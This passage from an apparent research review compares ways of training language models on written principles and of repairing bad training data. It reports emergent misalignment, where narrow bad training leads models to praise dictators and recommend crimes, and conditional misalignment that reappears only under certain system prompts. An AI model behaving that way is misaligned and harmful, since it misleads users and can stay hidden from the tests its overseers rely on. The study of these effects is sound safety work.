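Bell and colleagues tried both kinds of training. They drew 2,000 requests from real chatbot conversations, ran *Reflect* on them, and trained one copy of GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 revised answers and another on 1,364 pairs. GPT-4.1 then rated the models' answers from 1 to 5 on the twelve unusual principles. The last two rows of the table come from their main experiment and show how the untrained model performs with the principles in its prompt.

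| GPT-4.1-mini | Principles in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No | 1.68 |
| After preference training | No | 1.70 |
| After training on revised answers | No | 4.60 |
| Untrained, draft only | Yes | 4.55 |
| Untrained, full *Reflect* | Yes | 4.65 |

The untrained model scored only 1.68 because few assistants offer a Buddhist idea or a postcolonial critique unasked. Supervised training taught the model to include such things, which raised its score to about that of an untrained model with the principles in its prompt. Training was therefore a very good substitute for the prompt, but the scores don't show that it did much more. The group gives only averages for the trained models, although *Reflect*'s main benefit was in reducing rare violations. The judge also probably gives higher scores to answers that name the principles, which could have helped a model that had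 learned to name them every time.

The preference-trained model's 1.70 is a negligible gain of 0.02, though Bell and colleagues count it as an improvement. The small gain is weak evidence against DPO, because the supervised and preference runs had very different settings. Supervised training made three passes through its data with a learning-rate multiplier of 2, while preference training made two passes with a multiplier of 0.1.

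The answer pairs may be a bigger problem. The rejected answers appear to be *Reflect*'s drafts, which the model wrote with all twelve principles in its prompt. Both answers in a pair would then follow the principles far better than answers the model writes without them. DPO would teach the model the small difference between a good draft and a slightly better revision, but it would not teach the model to mention the principles. *Reflect* did not test this, but a developer could avoid the problem by using answers written without the constitution as the rejected ones.

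*Thomson* (2026) describes pairs closer to this design. Subject experts edited or rewrote a model's original answers to fit a written constitution, and three open models did the same for a larger set. In each pair, the original was the rejected answer.

Preference training can work in other settings. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares supervised training with DPO, using identical data and settings. Supervised training raised accuracy by 3.5 and 1.9 percentage points on two tests, while DPO raised it by 15.9 and 35.3. However, those models were learning to judge which of two answers was better, a task much closer to DPO's objective than writing an answer is.

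*Beyond Preferences* combines critique, revision and DPO to train two versions of Mistral 7B, each on a different constitution. The researchers read each model's answers to 100 provocative requests. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of answers from the model whose constitution included general principles from a survey about how AI should behave. The figure was 37% for the other model, whose constitution came only from people's choices between pairs of answers. The constitution's content evidently affected the model's behaviour, so a developer has to get the principles right before training on them.

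Using a trained model inside *Reflect* sometimes made the final answers worse, perhaps because drafts that named the principles without following them passed the self-check. Bell and colleagues also suggest that a model may find it harder to criticise an answer that is almost right. If either explanation is correct, the trained model should write the drafts and a different model should check them.

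### Emergent misalignment

Developers also have to decide what to do with bad answers already in their training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers that had nothing to do with code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Most of the broader effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intent behind the code.

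The same paper links the effect to a pattern of internal activity that exists before the harmful training. Removing the pattern throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, and adding it to a model without harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This is strong evidence that the pattern matters in the models tested, but the wider explanation is unsettled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the competing accounts are based on different models and data, so the existing results don't show which is right.

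If a developer trains a model on logged conversations, bad advice in them about CVs or medicine could affect the model's answers on other subjects too.

### Correcting bad answers instead of deleting them

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared deleting bad examples with keeping their questions and replacing the answers.

He fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B on a mix of 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary chat examples. In different versions of this mix, he left a random quarter of the bad examples (1,712) unchanged, deleted them or corrected them. He trained on each version three times, with different random starting points but the same number of steps.

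Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model, wrote the corrections. It was instructed to answer the same question for the same situation, accurately and safely, and to give real advice instead of a referral, while keeping the original's format and tone and staying within 25% of its length. These instructions are sensible for any rewriter because they rule out bare refusals and padded answers.

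To measure misalignment, Epifano asked each trained model 56 open questions from Betley's group, repeating each question 20 times. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment. It was 28.5% when all the bad examples were left in the training data.

| Bad examples changed | Misalignment rate after deletion | Misalignment rate after correction |
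|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting a quarter of the examples lowered the rate by 7.3 percentage points more than deleting them did, though with only three runs the true difference could be anywhere from 1.5 to 13.2 points. The difference at 50% is larger and more certain, and the one at 10% could be chance. The model trained on corrections also gave better answers to 200 other medical questions, scoring 12.9 points higher out of 100 at the 25% level. Multiple-choice medical tests did not show these differences. Accuracy stayed within one point of the original model's on every combined test, while judged answer quality varied by more than fifty points.

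Correcting a quarter of the bad examples gives a lower misalignment rate than deleting half of them (19.5% against 26.3%), even though it leaves a larger share of bad examples in the training data (37.5% against 33%). This may be mainly because the medical examples that remain after deletion are all bad, so the model has no good medical advice to learn from.

If a developer deletes every logged conversation in which the model told an applicant to invent a job, the training data will contain fewer lies, but it may also contain no examples of how to explain an employment gap honestly.

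### What made the corrections work

In a further test, rewording 10% of the bad answers while keeping their advice left the rate at 29.6%, so new wording alone did not seem to help. Deleting the 1,712 examples and adding good answers to new medical questions gave 23.1%, which was better than plain deletion but worse than 19.5%. Good answers about bicycles, pets, home repairs and the outdoors also lowered the rate. Telling the rewriter to be especially careful and avoid harm made no measurable difference to those answers.

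Some of the benefit therefore comes from good examples in general, which weakens the case for correcting the specific answers that were wrong. Epifano accepts this objection. In a second set of three runs, corrections no longer had a statistically clear advantage over good answers to new medical questions. Correcting the answers to the original questions did produce better medical answers, which is reason enough to do it when the developer already has the corrected versions.

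The advantage over deletion also appeared with Gemma 4 12B (5.1 points) and with bad financial advice (14.9 points). Epifano cites earlier work by Lee and colleagues in which filtering was no better than random deletion for six of seven behaviours, but did remove emergent misalignment when the training data mixed risky financial advice with ordinary chat.

Corrections can also partly repair a model that is already misaligned. Epifano briefly trained the models with a 28.5% misalignment rate on 1,712 more examples. The rate fell to 14.9% with ordinary chat, 2.4% with corrections of the original bad answers and 2.5% with good answers to other medical questions. The models' medical answers were still at least 10 points worse than those of the original model.

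A low rate on these questions may also hide a remaining problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but substantial misalignment returned on two of eight questions when a coding-related system prompt resembled the harmful training data. Epifano did not run such a test. His main experiment also changed only a very small part of one model, so the results may differ when training changes all of it.

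### Errors that remain in the corrections

The rewriter removed nearly all the bad advice, cutting the average bad-advice score from 81.0 to 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. Still, one judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 14 of the 1,712 corrections (0.8%) above 50, while another, GPT-4.1, scored only two above 50. The judges disagreed much more under a stricter standard, so the true number of errors is uncertain. GPT-4.1 failed 0.47% of the corrections under that standard, and Luna failed 7.9%, or about 135 answers.

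Epifano kept these answers in the training data and did not test their effect separately. At the 25% level, the data also contained 5,137 bad answers that he had deliberately left unchanged. Another 14 would increase that total by less than 0.3%, so the experiment could hardly have detected any harm from them. The experiment shows that imperfect corrections were much better than the original answers, but not that a 0.8% error rate is safe for a developer whose data is otherwise clean.

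The number of errors may not be a good guide to the harm they cause either. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the worst ones differ from model to model. Checking the answers is practical here, since a second judge could pick out the 135 doubtful ones and a doctor could read them in a day.

### How good the rewriter has to be

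An older experiment suggests that a weak rewriter produces worse training data. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) took texts from the web, had a model write a question for each text to answer, and had Llama 2 70B Chat rewrite the text as a better answer. They also tried a 7-billion-parameter chat model and a version of Llama 2 with less training as an assistant. Models trained on either of these rewriters' answers won fewer comparisons than models trained on Llama 2 70B Chat's.

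The rewriter can use facts from the original text that it couldn't produce on its own. When asked about the Chicago Symphony Orchestra's first tour of Russia, Llama 2 70B Chat gave the wrong year and invented several recordings. When it rewrote a web page about the tour, it kept the right year and the real recordings. But it expanded a one-sentence press release into a long one with invented quotations from Apple's chief executive, despite an instruction to try not to add facts. Training on such rewrites may teach the model to invent things.

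Training on rewritten texts gave a 90.2% win rate against an older OpenAI model, compared with 87.6% for training on answers the rewriter wrote from scratch. In a later test that adjusted for answer length and used a stronger opponent, the two methods scored 17.9% and 17.8%, so the advantage may be very small.

In studies from 2025 and 2026, the benefit of a larger rewriter depended on the task. For rephrasing web text, a large model adds little. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports a gain over ordinary web data of 3.3 percentage points with a 3-billion-parameter rewriter and 3.7 with an 8-billion-parameter one. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), a model with 270 million parameters was too small, but one with 1 billion did slightly better than one with 27 billion. For simplifying step-by-step reasoning, *Ladders of Thought* (2026) found that stronger rewriters gave better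 training data because weaker ones introduced inconsistencies.

Rephrasing a sound text takes little knowledge, but a rewriter that changes reasoning has to keep it correct. Correcting an answer that conflicts with stated values can resemble either task, depending on how much expertise the correction needs. None of these three studies tested value corrections. The closest evidence is Epifano's comparison at the 10% level, where the inexpensive rewriter's corrections gave a misalignment rate of 24.8% and good answers by GPT-4o gave 25.1%. With only three runs each, the true difference could be up to about 3 points either way.

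In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), training on reasoning rewritten by a separate teacher model instilled the desired trait more strongly but lowered the trained model's accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Accuracy may have fallen because the teacher's text differs from what the model would normally write.

*ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) describes a way to stay closer to the model's own writing. The model revises its own answers, and training uses only the revisions that a verifier accepts. The ideal target gives each answer a probability proportional to

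π(y | x) × [1 if the verifier accepts y, otherwise 0]

This removes the wrong answers without changing the model's preferences among the right ones. The method was designed for answers that software can compare with a known solution. For stated values, a judge would have to replace that software, and the model would learn from every bad answer the judge accepted.
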